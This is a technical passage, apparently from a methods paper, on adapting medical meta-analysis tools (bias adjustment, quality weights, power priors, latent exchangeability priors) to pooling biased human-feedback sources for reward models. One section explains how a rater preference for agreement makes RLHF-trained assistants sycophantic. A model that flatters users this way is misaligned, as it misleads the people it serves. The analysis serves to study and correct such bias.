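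A calibration task would narrow the interval. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, combined assessors' opinions with bias estimates from 64 earlier meta-analyses by treating one as a prior and the other as data. With normal distributions, this means weighting each estimate by its inverse variance. For the hurried readers, the assessors' +0.5 (standard deviation 0.4) and the calibration result of +0.58 (0.29) combine to +0.55 (0.23). The standard deviation of 0.2 for differences between workers and users stays the same, so that of the comparisons' total bias falls from 0.45 to 0.31. The comparisons' share of the weight rises from 21 to 34 per cent, and the pooled estimate becomes −0.05 with a standard error of 0.19. Combining the two bias estimates this way is valid only if the assessors chose their range before they saw the calibration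 result, since otherwise the team counts the same evidence twice.

### Why quality weights cannot correct a direction

Some medical reviewers make only the second change, giving weaker studies less weight but leaving their estimates as they are. *Network meta-analysis incorporating randomized controlled trials and non-randomized comparative cohort studies* (Cameron, Fireman and colleagues, 2015) describes the two changes separately, as ways to adjust observational results used as prior information for trials. An analyst can inflate the variance to reduce the influence of the observational studies, and can shift the mean to correct an over- or underestimate. The paper adds that researchers have not agreed on how large an adjustment to make.

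Villner and Bottai describe a well-known weighting scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best, which assigns each study a quality weight according to its design. Randomized trials get 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series (reports on a group of patients without a comparison group) 0.2. The weight has a definition in terms of bias:

$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_{I,i}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the external bias, assumed to be the same for every study, and $\sigma_{I,i}^2$ is the variance of study *i*'s internal bias. A weight of 0.5 means the two variances are equal, and a weight of 0.2 means the internal variance is four times as large as the external one. The total variance from bias is therefore twice as large for a registry study as for a trial, and five times as large for a case series. The scheme assumes that the biases average zero or that the analyst has already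 subtracted them.

When the biases don't average to zero, the pooled result has an expected error of $\sum w_i\mu_i / \sum w_i$. Changing the weights changes this error, but as long as the weights are positive, the pooled estimate stays within the range of the individual estimates. In the length example, the estimates are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. If users are indifferent to the extra words, all three are too high, and every weighted average of them will be at least 0.10. Subtracting the biases can bring the pooled estimate below that.

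Weights can still do well when at least some of the sources are nearly right. Suppose the team gives the demonstrations a quality weight of 1, the corrections 0.5 and the comparisons 0.2, and uses the random-effects estimate of τ² as the variance of the external bias. The pooled estimate is then 0.24, almost the same as the bias-adjusted 0.23. The two estimates are close because the assessors judged the demonstrations and corrections to have little bias on average. The weights would not have helped if the experts had also written too much.

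Statisticians disagree about whether quality weights are worth using. Greenland and O'Rourke, in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis* (2001), argue that weighting by a quality score itself biases the pooled estimate, so it is justified only if it reduces variance by enough to outweigh that bias. They prefer to model how results vary with each aspect of quality. Mao (2026), in *Adjusting meta-analyses for study quality*, replies that reviewers cannot avoid the issue, because a meta-analysis without quality weights implicitly treats all studies as equally good. In Mao's simulations, quality weights reduced bias and improved the coverage of confidence intervals when the reliability of the quality scale was above 0.5. The two positions can be reconciled, because giving more weight to better studies can help when they have less bias, as they often do, but it cannot remove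 a bias that they also have.

Reviewers who know the direction of a bias have sometimes subtracted it. Villner and Bottai cite Wolpert and Mengersen's analysis of passive smoking and cancer, where a study may misclassify who was exposed to smoke. Wolpert and Mengersen estimated the resulting errors from US Environmental Protection Agency reports and removed them from each study's result. A team collecting human feedback that has measured how often workers pick the longer of two equally good answers can likewise subtract that bias. Using a general quality score instead would waste that information.

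### What the adjustment did to the anti-D studies

In 2009, Turner and colleagues reanalysed eight antenatal studies of women whose blood is Rhesus negative. If such a woman carries a Rhesus positive baby, her body may start to make antibodies that endanger later babies. Doctors call this sensitization, and they already gave an injection of anti-D immunoglobulin after birth to prevent it. The studies tested whether a routine injection during pregnancy would prevent more cases. Only one was randomized, and most of the others compared treated women with women from earlier years.

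The randomized trial alone was inconclusive. Its odds ratio for sensitization was 0.56, where values below 1 favour the injection, but the interval ran from 0.14 to 2.24. *Targeted antenatal anti-D prophylaxis for RhD-negative pregnant women* notes that a later Cochrane review of two trials also found no conclusive evidence of a benefit.

With the four authors as assessors, the adjustments changed the pooled result as follows:

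| Biases subtracted | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Estimate of τ² |
|---|---|---|
| None (random-effects) | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.05 |
| Additive | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.57) | 0 |
| Additive and proportional | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) | 0 |

Adjusting for the biases barely moved the pooled estimate but almost tripled its variance. By Turner and colleagues' reckoning, the pooled result was as informative as a single large study with about 90 cases of sensitization before the adjustment, and one with about 35 afterwards. The most precise study lost the most precision. Its standard error nearly doubled when the assessors allowed for additive biases, then grew by another 74 per cent when they allowed for proportional ones.

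The full adjustment moved the estimate about 10 per cent further from no effect on the log scale, although the assessors thought that many additive biases had made the injection look more effective than it was. Some proportional biases had made it look less effective. In a Swedish study, for example, false positive tests in both groups had probably diluted the effect, and most women had one injection, whereas the target policy was two.

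The fall in τ² to zero is weaker evidence for the adjustment than it seems, because wider error bars make any set of results look more consistent. The full adjustment almost tripled the typical variance within a study, which would have reduced the estimate of τ² anyway. But the studies' estimates also moved closer together, and the variance between them fell by 61 per cent. That is better evidence that the assessors had identified real biases, though they had read the original papers and could have been influenced by the results.

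*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with ten studies and more suitable assessors. Four people with quantitative expertise judged the internal biases, and four who knew the treatment judged the external ones. This time the adjustment moved the odds ratio towards no effect, from 0.25 (0.18 to 0.36) to 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56). Without the two added studies, the adjusted odds ratio was still 0.31 (0.16 to 0.61). The same eight studies had given 0.25 in 2009, so the difference came from the new judgements of bias.

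Both analyses support giving the injection, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is small compared with the width of either interval. The disagreement over direction would matter more if the decision were close. It also shows how much the subtraction depends on the assessors, and other evidence suggests that people find it hard to tell which studies are more biased. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* used pairs of trials that differed greatly in bias according to a statistical model. Assessors who read summaries of the trials judged the two to be equally biased 68 per cent of the time. The anti-D example shows that the method is workable and gives stable conclusions, but not that it makes estimates more accurate, because no large trial has shown whether 0.25 or 0.31 is closer to the truth.

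### From one number to a reward function

The examples so far pool estimates of one number, but a reward function has to score every possible answer. Assessors cannot give a bias for each of them. They can judge how a few features sway each source, such as length, headings, or agreement with the user's opinion. If the vector φ(*x*) lists these features of an answer *x*, and $b_k$ lists how strongly source *k* wrongly favours each one, then source *k* gives feedback as if the reward were

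$$r_k(x) = r(x) + b_k \cdot \phi(x)$$

Suppose workers wrongly add 0.3 to an answer's reward for every 100 words and 0.5 for headings. A plain answer of 200 words has a true reward of 1.0, and an answer of 400 words with headings has a true reward of 0.5. The workers therefore value the two answers at 1.6 and 2.2. With β = 1, they pick the longer answer 65 per cent of the time, while unbiased users would pick it 38 per cent.

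The team can put $r_k$ into the choice formulas for comparisons, demonstrations and the other kinds of feedback, and add a normal prior for each source's biases, with mean $m_k$ and covariance $S_k$. Leaving out constants, it then looks for the reward function and biases that maximize

$$\sum_k \sum_i \log P(c_{ki} \mid r + b_k\cdot\phi,\ C_{ki}, \beta_k)\ -\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (b_k - m_k)^\top S_k^{-1} (b_k - m_k)$$

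The values of $m_k$ and $S_k$ come from the assessors' ranges or from calibration tasks. After fitting, the developers train the assistant on *r* alone, without the bias terms. If the reward is θ times length and each source's estimate has a roughly normal error, this method gives the same answer as the bias-adjusted formula with τ² = 0.

This model is a proposal, but researchers have already used parts of it for single sources of comparisons. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French site where people choose between answers from two language models. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with a rating for each language model and adds terms for the differences in presentation features, including length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the reward for an answer *y* into quality and length:

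$$r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + \rho\,\text{len}(y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and ρ is a coefficient for length. Keeping only $r_q$ discards any reward for length itself, which assumes that users don't value extra words once quality is fixed. That assumption may be wrong. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which also removes the effect of length, concedes that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for longer ones. The prior in the proposed model lets the team attribute only part of the length effect to bias. *What Wins a Vote?* similarly warns against reading its adjusted ratings as pure skill.

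### Why a shared bias stays invisible

What Ferrara and colleagues proved for annotators also holds for sources: the feedback can reveal how their biases differ, but not how large the average bias is. Choose any vector *c*, add *c*·φ(*x*) to the reward function, and subtract *c* from every source's bias. Then

$$\big(r(x) + c\cdot\phi(x)\big) + (b_k - c)\cdot\phi(x) = r(x) + b_k\cdot\phi(x)$$

for every source and every answer, so the new version predicts exactly the same feedback as the old one. In the length example, all three rows of this table fit the estimates equally well:

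| True reward per 100 words | Bias of comparisons | Bias of demonstrations | Bias of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.23 | +0.37 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

In every row, the comparisons favour length by 0.40 more than the demonstrations do and by 0.50 more than the corrections do. The team can use only the prior to judge which row is closest to the truth. With unlimited feedback from all three sources, the team would know these differences exactly, but the standard error of the reward would still be 0.09, entirely because of the assessors' ranges.

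*Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions* (2026) uses the same cancellation in visual labelling. It assumes that each collection of labels reflects a meaning shared by all the collections, plus that collection's own preferences for certain labels. Subtracting one collection's log-odds from another's removes the shared meaning and leaves only the difference in preferences. The paper also assumes that the collections cover similar material. A team studying how sources of feedback differ needs a similar assumption. If its comparisons were all about tax and its demonstrations all about poetry, a difference in the reward for length might come from the topic rather than the type of feedback.

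If a reward model has no bias terms, a bias that annotators share becomes part of the reward it learns. Ferrara and colleagues prove this by splitting each annotator's bias into the group average and a personal deviation. The average depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it can become part of the reward that a language model learns. The deviations depend on who gave the label, which the model never observes, so no single reward function can reproduce them. In practice, they make the labels less consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how the average enters the reward in a Bradley–Terry model. If working conditions raise the share of workers choosing long answers from 45 to 60 per cent, a reward model that fits those choices exactly adds 0.61 to the reward difference between long and short answers. They warn that training the assistant on this reward can make the bias more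 visible in its answers.

Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, could be such a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that affirm a user's position, the learned reward will favour agreement too. The result applies to the best possible reward model with unlimited data, so neither more labels nor a larger model would fix the problem. Other kinds of feedback might not fix it either. If workers pick flattering answers, experts soften their disagreement when they write, and editors leave the compliments in, every source may overrate agreement by 0.3. The pooled reward for agreement will then also be 0.3 too high, but *Q* will be small and the estimate of τ² will be close to zero, as they would be if every source were unbiased.

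Some medical models are meant to estimate the bias from the studies themselves. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, fitted one to 76 studies of classes taught by two teachers. Their model assumes that biased studies share a mean bias, typically in a known direction. The results still depended heavily on the prior for how common bias was, because bias was hard to distinguish from ordinary heterogeneity in the data. In a simulation, the model recovered the true effect when the priors were well chosen.

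Jung and Aloe also found that an ordinary random-effects model scored better than the adjusted one on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. This does not count strongly against the adjustment, because the measure estimates how well a model would predict more studies like those it was fitted to, and removing a bias that those studies share doesn't improve such predictions. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same workers has the same problem, because a model that has learned the workers' preference for longer responses will score better than one that has corrected for it.

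Evidence from outside the sources can resolve the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with a related case, in which each answer has a mean reward and a standard deviation that reflects how much people disagree about it. Comparisons alone cannot determine both functions, but the paper proves that they become identifiable if the learner also has outside measurements, for each answer, of the probabilities that its reward exceeds two fixed thresholds. For the feature model, the team needs to know one source's bias for each feature. If a careful experiment showed that the experts' demonstrations had no length bias, the team could calculate the other two biases in the table from the differences. The team would need separate evidence for headings and flattery.

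### When biases move together

The bias-adjusted formula also assumes that the sources' biases are independent, which is doubtful if, for example, experts and editors both prefer brevity. Turner and colleagues did not model such dependence because correlations are hard to elicit.

If the team can put a number on the correlations, it replaces the separate variances with a covariance matrix *V*. The diagonal holds each source's total variance, $s_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \tau^2$, and the other entries hold the covariances between the biases. With **y** for the estimates, **μ** for the bias means and **1** for a column of ones,

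$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top V^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \boldsymbol\mu)}{\mathbf{1}^\top V^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top V^{-1}\mathbf{1}}}$$

In the length example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of biases leaves the estimate at 0.23 but raises its standard error from 0.14 to 0.17. The interval widens to between −0.11 and 0.57.

The error becomes much larger when a team pools many sources of the same kind. Suppose it buys comparisons from several suppliers, each with a standard error of 0.10 and a bias with a standard deviation of 0.20. Part of that bias is shared by all the suppliers, such as a habit of skimming common to paid workers, and has a standard deviation of 0.15. The rest is specific to each supplier and has a standard deviation of 0.13.

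| Suppliers | Standard error if biases are independent | Standard error with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Adding more suppliers cannot bring the standard error below 0.15. Turner and colleagues point out the same limit in a medical model by Welton and colleagues, where the biased studies in a meta-analysis share an unknown mean bias. Since people find correlations hard to estimate, the assessors could give one range for the bias that all paid workers share and another for how much suppliers differ. The team can calculate the covariances from those two ranges, because the covariance between any two suppliers' biases is the variance of the shared bias, here 0.15², or 0.0225.

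## Discounting a source with a power prior

Bias adjustment requires specifying the direction and size of each source's bias. A team that distrusts a source but cannot say which way it errs can instead count each label from that source as a fraction of a label. Medical statisticians do this with a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 for reusing data from earlier trials.

Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, write the power prior for several earlier data sets. For *K* sources of feedback, it becomes

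$$\pi(r \mid D_1, \dots, D_K, a_0) \propto \left[\prod_{k=1}^{K} L(r \mid D_k)^{a_{0k}}\right] \pi_0(r)$$

Here $L(r \mid D_k)$ is the likelihood of source *k* under the reward function *r*, and $\pi_0(r)$ is the initial prior, or what the team believes before it sees any feedback. The discounting parameter $a_{0k}$ ranges from 0, which removes the source, to 1, which counts it in full. In medicine, the analyst multiplies the power prior by the undiscounted likelihood of the current trial. Human feedback has no equivalent of the current trial, so the team must decide which sources should get a power of 1.

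*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the discount as adding $a_0 \times n_0$ patients from an outside study of $n_0$ patients. For yes-or-no data, the analyst only has to multiply the counts by $a_0$, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows. Suppose the assistant's intended users make 100 careful comparisons and pick the long answer 45 times. The workers made 10,000 comparisons and picked the long answer 6,000 times and the short one 4,000 times. If the team sets $a_0 = 0.01$, the workers' votes count as 60 and 40. With a uniform prior, the estimated share for long answers is then 52 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for $a_0 = 1$ and 45 per cent for $a_0 = 0$.

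*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* says an older data set may need discounting because it is so large that it overwhelms the new one or because it differs from the new one. With feedback, size alone is a poor reason to discount a source, because a larger set of independent, unbiased labels should carry more weight. Correlation between labels is a better reason. If 20 workers' 10,000 comparisons are worth only 385 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a power of 0.0385 gives them the weight of 385. Discounting for bias as well would lower the power further.

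### Loss coefficients as discounts

Developers usually train a reward model by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the feedback. *PREDILECT* (2024) describes the standard approach to comparisons, in which the reward model is a classifier that predicts people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The usual loss for such a classifier is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. If a developer adds up the losses from several sources with fixed coefficients $c_k$, the total is

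$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_k c_k \log L(r \mid D_k) + R(r)$$

where *R* is a regularizer, a penalty on extreme reward functions. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives

$$e^{-\text{loss}(r)} = \left[\prod_k L(r \mid D_k)^{c_k}\right] e^{-R(r)}$$

This is a power prior with $a_{0k} = c_k$ and with $e^{-R(r)}$ as the initial prior. A developer who sets the coefficients therefore decides how much to trust each source, even if they chose the values to make training stable or by trying a few. The equivalence holds only for terms that are log-likelihoods, so it does not cover every loss.

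A developer who leaves out the coefficients is still choosing how much weight each source gets. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) learns from comparisons and notes that other human data, such as demonstrations, can be included through the prior. If the developer puts the full likelihood of the demonstrations in the prior, the demonstrations have an $a_0$ of 1.

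Many training programs divide each source's loss by its number of labels before adding the sources together, which changes the powers without changing any visible coefficient. With 10,000 comparisons, 200 demonstrations and 100 corrections, a comparison then counts a hundredth as much as a correction, and a demonstration counts half as much as a correction. For the assistant, adding the losses from all the labels gave a reward difference of +0.39 in favour of long answers, while averaging within each source first gives −0.03. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each source during training has the same effect on average.

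Some losses have coefficients above 1. According to *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, it generally makes no sense to weight historical data more heavily than current data. A coefficient of 5 treats each label as five independent labels that agree, which makes the standard error of that source too small by a factor of 2.2. The developer can divide all the coefficients and the regularizer by 5, which leaves the best-fitting reward function unchanged and gives a more accurate measure of its uncertainty.

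### Why the discount differs from beta

Lowering a source's rationality coefficient also makes each of its labels count for less, so it may look like another way to apply a discount. To see the difference, take a comparison between two answers whose rewards differ by *d*, and let *p* be the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the better one. The information that the comparison carries about *d* is the curvature of its log-likelihood, multiplied by the discount:

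$$I = a_0\, \beta^2\, p(1-p) \approx \frac{a_0\, \beta^2}{4} \quad \text{when } p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Setting $a_0$ to 0.25 or β to 0.5 therefore cuts the information to a quarter. But the two changes have different effects on the estimate. Raising a likelihood to a power makes its peak flatter and leaves the peak in the same place. Changing β moves it, because the data determine only the product of β and the reward difference. For the workers' 60 per cent share, the results are:

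| Setting | Estimated reward difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, $a_0$ = 1 | +0.4 | 0.02 |
| β = 1, $a_0$ = 0.25 | +0.4 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.5, $a_0$ = 1 | +0.8 | 0.04 |

If people choose carelessly, β is low and a 60 per cent share understates how strongly they prefer long answers. A low $a_0$ instead reflects doubt that the share is the right thing to measure.

Confusing β with $a_0$ can make a bias worse. In the example about the reward for 100 extra words, the estimates were 0.60 from the comparisons, 0.20 from the demonstrations and 0.10 from the corrections, and fixed-effect pooling gave 0.47. Suppose the team distrusts the comparisons and halves their β. The estimate from the comparisons doubles to 1.20, and the pooled estimate rises to 0.55 even though the comparisons now have less weight. Setting $a_0$ to 0.25 instead lowers the pooled estimate from 0.47 to 0.33. A team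 can use both numbers for one source, fitting β on calibration tasks and setting $a_0$ to reflect doubts that those tasks cannot settle.

### A fixed discount and a growing source

The standard errors in the length example were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. If the team discounts the comparisons with $a_0 = 0.2$ and counts the other two sources in full, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.2 \times 100 \times 0.60 + 25 \times 0.20 + 16 \times 0.10}{0.2 \times 100 + 25 + 16} = 0.30$$

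with a standard error of 0.13. This is not far from the bias-adjusted 0.23. But if the team buys 100 times as many comparisons, their standard error falls to 0.01, and the same discount now leaves them with 98 per cent of the weight. The pooled estimate rises to 0.59, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.63. A fixed fraction of a huge source is still huge.

The discount therefore has to shrink as the source grows. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, start from a theorem that Chen and Ibrahim published in 2006, which links the discount to a random-effects model. If *v* is that model's between-study variance, the true values behind two data sets differ from each other with variance 2*v*. For normally distributed data and no prior knowledge of the mean, the power prior gives the same answer as the random-effects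 model when

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{2v\, n_0/\sigma_0^2 + 1}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of observations in the discounted data set and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of one observation. The ratio $\sigma_0^2/n_0$ is the squared standard error. For the comparisons, the assessors gave the bias a standard deviation of 0.20, so 2*v* is 0.04. With a standard error of 0.10 the formula gives $a_0 = 0.2$, and with a standard error of 0.01 it gives 0.0025.

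| Treatment of the comparisons | Estimate with standard error 0.10 | Estimate with standard error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Fixed discount of 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Discount that shrinks with the data | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Bias adjustment of all three sources | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The shrinking discount is the same as adding the variance of the bias to the comparisons' squared standard error. Bias adjustment also subtracts the expected bias, but the discount does not, so it reduces the bias in the pooled estimate without removing it unless it drops the source entirely. In the larger data set, the comparisons keep 38 per cent of the weight, so if they overstate the reward for length by 0.30, the pooled estimate is still 0.11 too high. A discount of zero, which drops the comparisons, lowers the estimate only to 0.16, the average of the other two sources.

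### Estimating the discount from the data

A team may prefer to base the discount on how well the sources agree, which statisticians call dynamic borrowing. The crudest version tests whether two data sets differ and pools them fully if the test finds no difference. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024) describes this approach as all or nothing. The power prior allows values in between if the analyst treats $a_0$ as another unknown and gives it its own prior, usually a beta distribution.

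The obvious way to do this fails. If a developer makes the coefficient of a loss term trainable, the program will push it to zero. The loss from predicting people's choices is never negative, so removing the term always reduces the total. The cause is a missing constant. The normalized power prior includes it:

$$\pi(r, a_0 \mid D_0) = \frac{L(r \mid D_0)^{a_0}\, \pi_0(r)}{C(a_0)}\, \pi(a_0), \qquad C(a_0) = \int L(r \mid D_0)^{a_0}\, \pi_0(r)\, dr$$

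Here $D_0$ is the source the team may discount. Dividing by $C(a_0)$ makes the prior over reward functions add up to 1 for each value of $a_0$. When $a_0$ is fixed, $C(a_0)$ is the same for every reward function, so the team can ignore it.

*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that without the normalizing constant, the result depends on irrelevant details of how the analyst writes the likelihood. Suppose workers choose the long answer in six of ten comparisons. The analyst can use the probability of that exact sequence of choices or the probability of six long answers in any order. The second is 210 times larger, because 210 sequences contain exactly six long answers, but both carry the same information about the workers' preference. Without the constant, switching to the larger version multiplies the support for $a_0 = 1$ over $a_0 = 0$ by 210.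 Including the constant cancels this factor.

The normalized version can still discount a source too heavily. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) prove that if two data sets grow in proportion and their estimates keep differing by any fixed amount, the distribution of $a_0$ concentrates at zero. Their proof covers generalized linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same preferences, so with enough data the method would exclude even a source whose bias is too small to matter.

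Agreement has a much weaker effect. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, use two trials that compared the same two drugs for a type of diarrhoea. The log risk ratios were 0.15 and 0.16, both with a standard error of 0.06. By their formula, starting from a uniform prior, the mean of $a_0$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. Even with identical estimates and unlimited new data, it would reach only 0.60. They suggest that this is because two data sets provide only one difference from which to judge how much data sets vary, however many patients each one contains. The estimate of τ² from a few sources had the same weakness.

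Human feedback creates a further problem, because the cheap source usually grows while the trusted ones stay small. For normal estimates, Pawel and colleagues' formula for the distribution of $a_0$ is

$$\pi(a_0 \mid \text{data}) \propto \pi(a_0)\; N\!\left(y \,\middle|\, y_0,\ s^2 + \frac{s_0^2}{a_0}\right)$$

where *y* and *s* are the trusted estimate and its standard error, and $y_0$ and $s_0$ belong to the source under discount. As $s_0$ approaches zero, the last term vanishes for all but the tiniest values of $a_0$. The data then say almost nothing about $a_0$, and its distribution returns to the prior.

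In the length example, the demonstrations and corrections together give an estimate of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.16. With a uniform prior on the comparisons' $a_0$, the mean discount is about 0.37 and the pooled estimate is 0.34. With 100 times as many comparisons, the mean discount rises to 0.46 and the pooled estimate to 0.58. The method therefore gives each biased comparison more weight when there are more of them, although the disagreement is the same size. This does not contradict the theorem about discounts collapsing to zero, because the theorem assumes that both data sets grow.

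Because of the link to random-effects models, the team can give *v* a prior that describes how much it expects sources to differ, then calculate the matching prior for $a_0$ instead of choosing one directly. That prior moves towards zero as the source grows. With several outside sources, independent priors on the discounts will not give an exact match, because the discounts must depend on each other through a single overall parameter.

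### Discounting features or individual labels

A power prior applies one discount to everything in a source. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, point out that a single number cannot show whether a source covers different people or similar people with different outcomes. Feedback sources can differ in similar ways, and reweighting can fix a wrong mix of topics but not a difference in how workers and users judge the same question. Statisticians have developed several alternatives that discount at other levels.

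A robust meta-analytic-predictive prior handles the risk that the outside sources are either useful or badly wrong. The analyst first fits a random-effects model to those sources and predicts the value that a new source would have. The prior is a mixture of this prediction, with weight γ, and a vague distribution, with weight 1 − γ. The trusted data then update the weight:

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma Z_I}{\gamma Z_I + (1-\gamma) Z_V}$$

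$Z_I$ and $Z_V$ are the probabilities of the trusted data under the informative and the vague prior. The width of the vague prior strongly affects γ. Suppose the informative prior from the comparisons has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.22, γ starts at 0.5, and the trusted estimate is 0.16, as before. If the vague prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, γ stays at about 0.51. With a standard deviation of 10, it rises to 0.91, because the wider prior spreads its probability so thinly that it gives an estimate of 0.16 a lower probability than the prior from the biased comparisons does.

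The commensurate prior gives each feature its own link between the sources. If $\theta_{0j}$ is the reward for feature *j* according to the outside source, the reward according to the trusted source has the prior

$$\theta_j \sim N\big(\theta_{0j},\ 1/\tau_j\big)$$

A large $\tau_j$ keeps the two values close together and a small one lets them differ, because $\tau_j$ is a precision, unlike the variance τ² in random-effects pooling. Chen and colleagues let $\tau_j$ be either about 200, which allows a typical difference of 0.07, or roughly between 0 and 3, which allows 0.58 or more. They warn that these defaults need checking for each problem. This prior would suit workers who agree with users about accuracy but favour length, because the team could use their judgements of accuracy without adopting their preference for length.

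A potential-bias model takes a similar approach, with one bias term per source. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) describes a version that pulls most biases strongly towards zero but allows a few to stay large. The assessors' ranges in bias adjustment can have a mean other than zero, whereas the prior in this model favours neither direction, so the direction of any estimated bias comes from the data.

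When only some of a source's labels are bad, the latent exchangeability prior is the best match. Alt, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, model the outside data as a mixture of groups:

$$p(x) = \gamma_1 f(x \mid \theta) + \sum_{j=2}^{J} \gamma_j f(x \mid \theta_j)$$

Records in the first group share the parameters θ of the trusted data, and records in the other groups have their own parameters. The model estimates each record's probability of belonging to the first group and weights the record accordingly. If half the workers read carefully and half click at random, this prior can in principle recover the careful half, whereas a power prior would discount both halves equally.

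Alt and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of a psoriasis drug. When half the historical patients came from the same model as the current ones, the method's mean squared error was about 33 per cent lower than without historical data, and a normalized power prior brought no such gain. When all or none of the historical patients matched, the two methods performed about equally well. In a real pair of psoriasis trials with very similar designs, the normalized power prior gave the more precise result, which is expected if nearly all the historical patients were relevant.

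The method does not work on yes-or-no feedback alone, because different mixtures can produce the same totals. If workers choose the long answer 60 per cent of the time overall, they may all do so at that rate, or half may do so 45 per cent of the time and the other half 75 per cent. Alt and colleagues say that the model needs at least one continuous covariate, which for comparisons could be the difference in word count. A team could also group workers instead of single labels, since several choices by one person help show which group she belongs to.

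The method also does not, by default, protect a small trusted sample from a very large source. Alt and colleagues cap $\gamma_1$ at the ratio of current to historical records so that the historical records cannot dominate. With 300 trusted labels and 10,000 comparisons, the cap would be 0.03. Chen and colleagues also cite a simulation in which the gain vanished as irrelevant records were added to a fixed number of relevant ones. Buying more labels from a careless supplier could therefore make the good labels harder to use.

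| Method | Unit of discounting | Source that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Power prior with a fixed discount | Whole source | One whose overall reliability the team can judge in advance |
| Normalized power prior | Whole source | One that the team can check against plenty of trusted data |
| Robust meta-analytic-predictive prior | All outside sources together | Sources that may be either useful or badly wrong |
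| Commensurate prior | Each feature | One that is wrong about some features only |
| Latent exchangeability prior | Each label | One in which only some labels are bad |

The choice of method can change the estimate. Chen and colleagues analysed a melanoma trial of 426 patients using data from an earlier trial of 262. Under one of their survival models, they estimated that the drug raised the share of patients without a relapse after two years by 5.3 percentage points when they ignored the earlier trial, 5.4 with a commensurate prior, 6.8 with latent exchangeability, 7.5 with a fixed discount of 0.5 and 8.0 with a normalized power prior. The commensurate prior borrowed almost nothing, partly because it linked only the effects of patient characteristics, while the result depended mainly on the baseline risk of relapse. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend that analysts report, alongside the estimate,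 how much each source contributed. A team pooling feedback could list the effective number of labels, $a_{0k} n_k$, for every source.

### Choosing a discount for a neural reward model

The normalized power prior is expensive when the reward function is a neural network, because $C(a_0)$ averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the network's weights. Ye and colleagues calculate it from the identity

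$$\log C(a_0) = \int_0^{a_0} E_{a^*}\big[\log L(r \mid D_0)\big]\, da^*$$

The expectation is over reward functions drawn from the power prior with discount $a^*$. It is computed at a grid of discount values, with more of them near zero, and interpolated between them. A team that uses 20 grid points and trains ten networks at each, as a rough substitute for proper sampling, needs 200 training runs for every source it might discount.

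A team can reduce the computation by freezing most of the network and estimating only the weights of its last layer. For comparisons, this turns the problem into a logistic regression on the features the network has already learned. *hdbayes* (2025), a software package for generalized linear models, includes the latent exchangeability prior and several of the other methods, though it may struggle with thousands of features. Huang, Lee and He instead trained a network on simulated pairs of data sets. For a new pair, it produced an approximate answer in about 8 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than standard sampling. It estimates one number at a time, such as the reward for length, and works only for the kinds of mismatch in the simulations.

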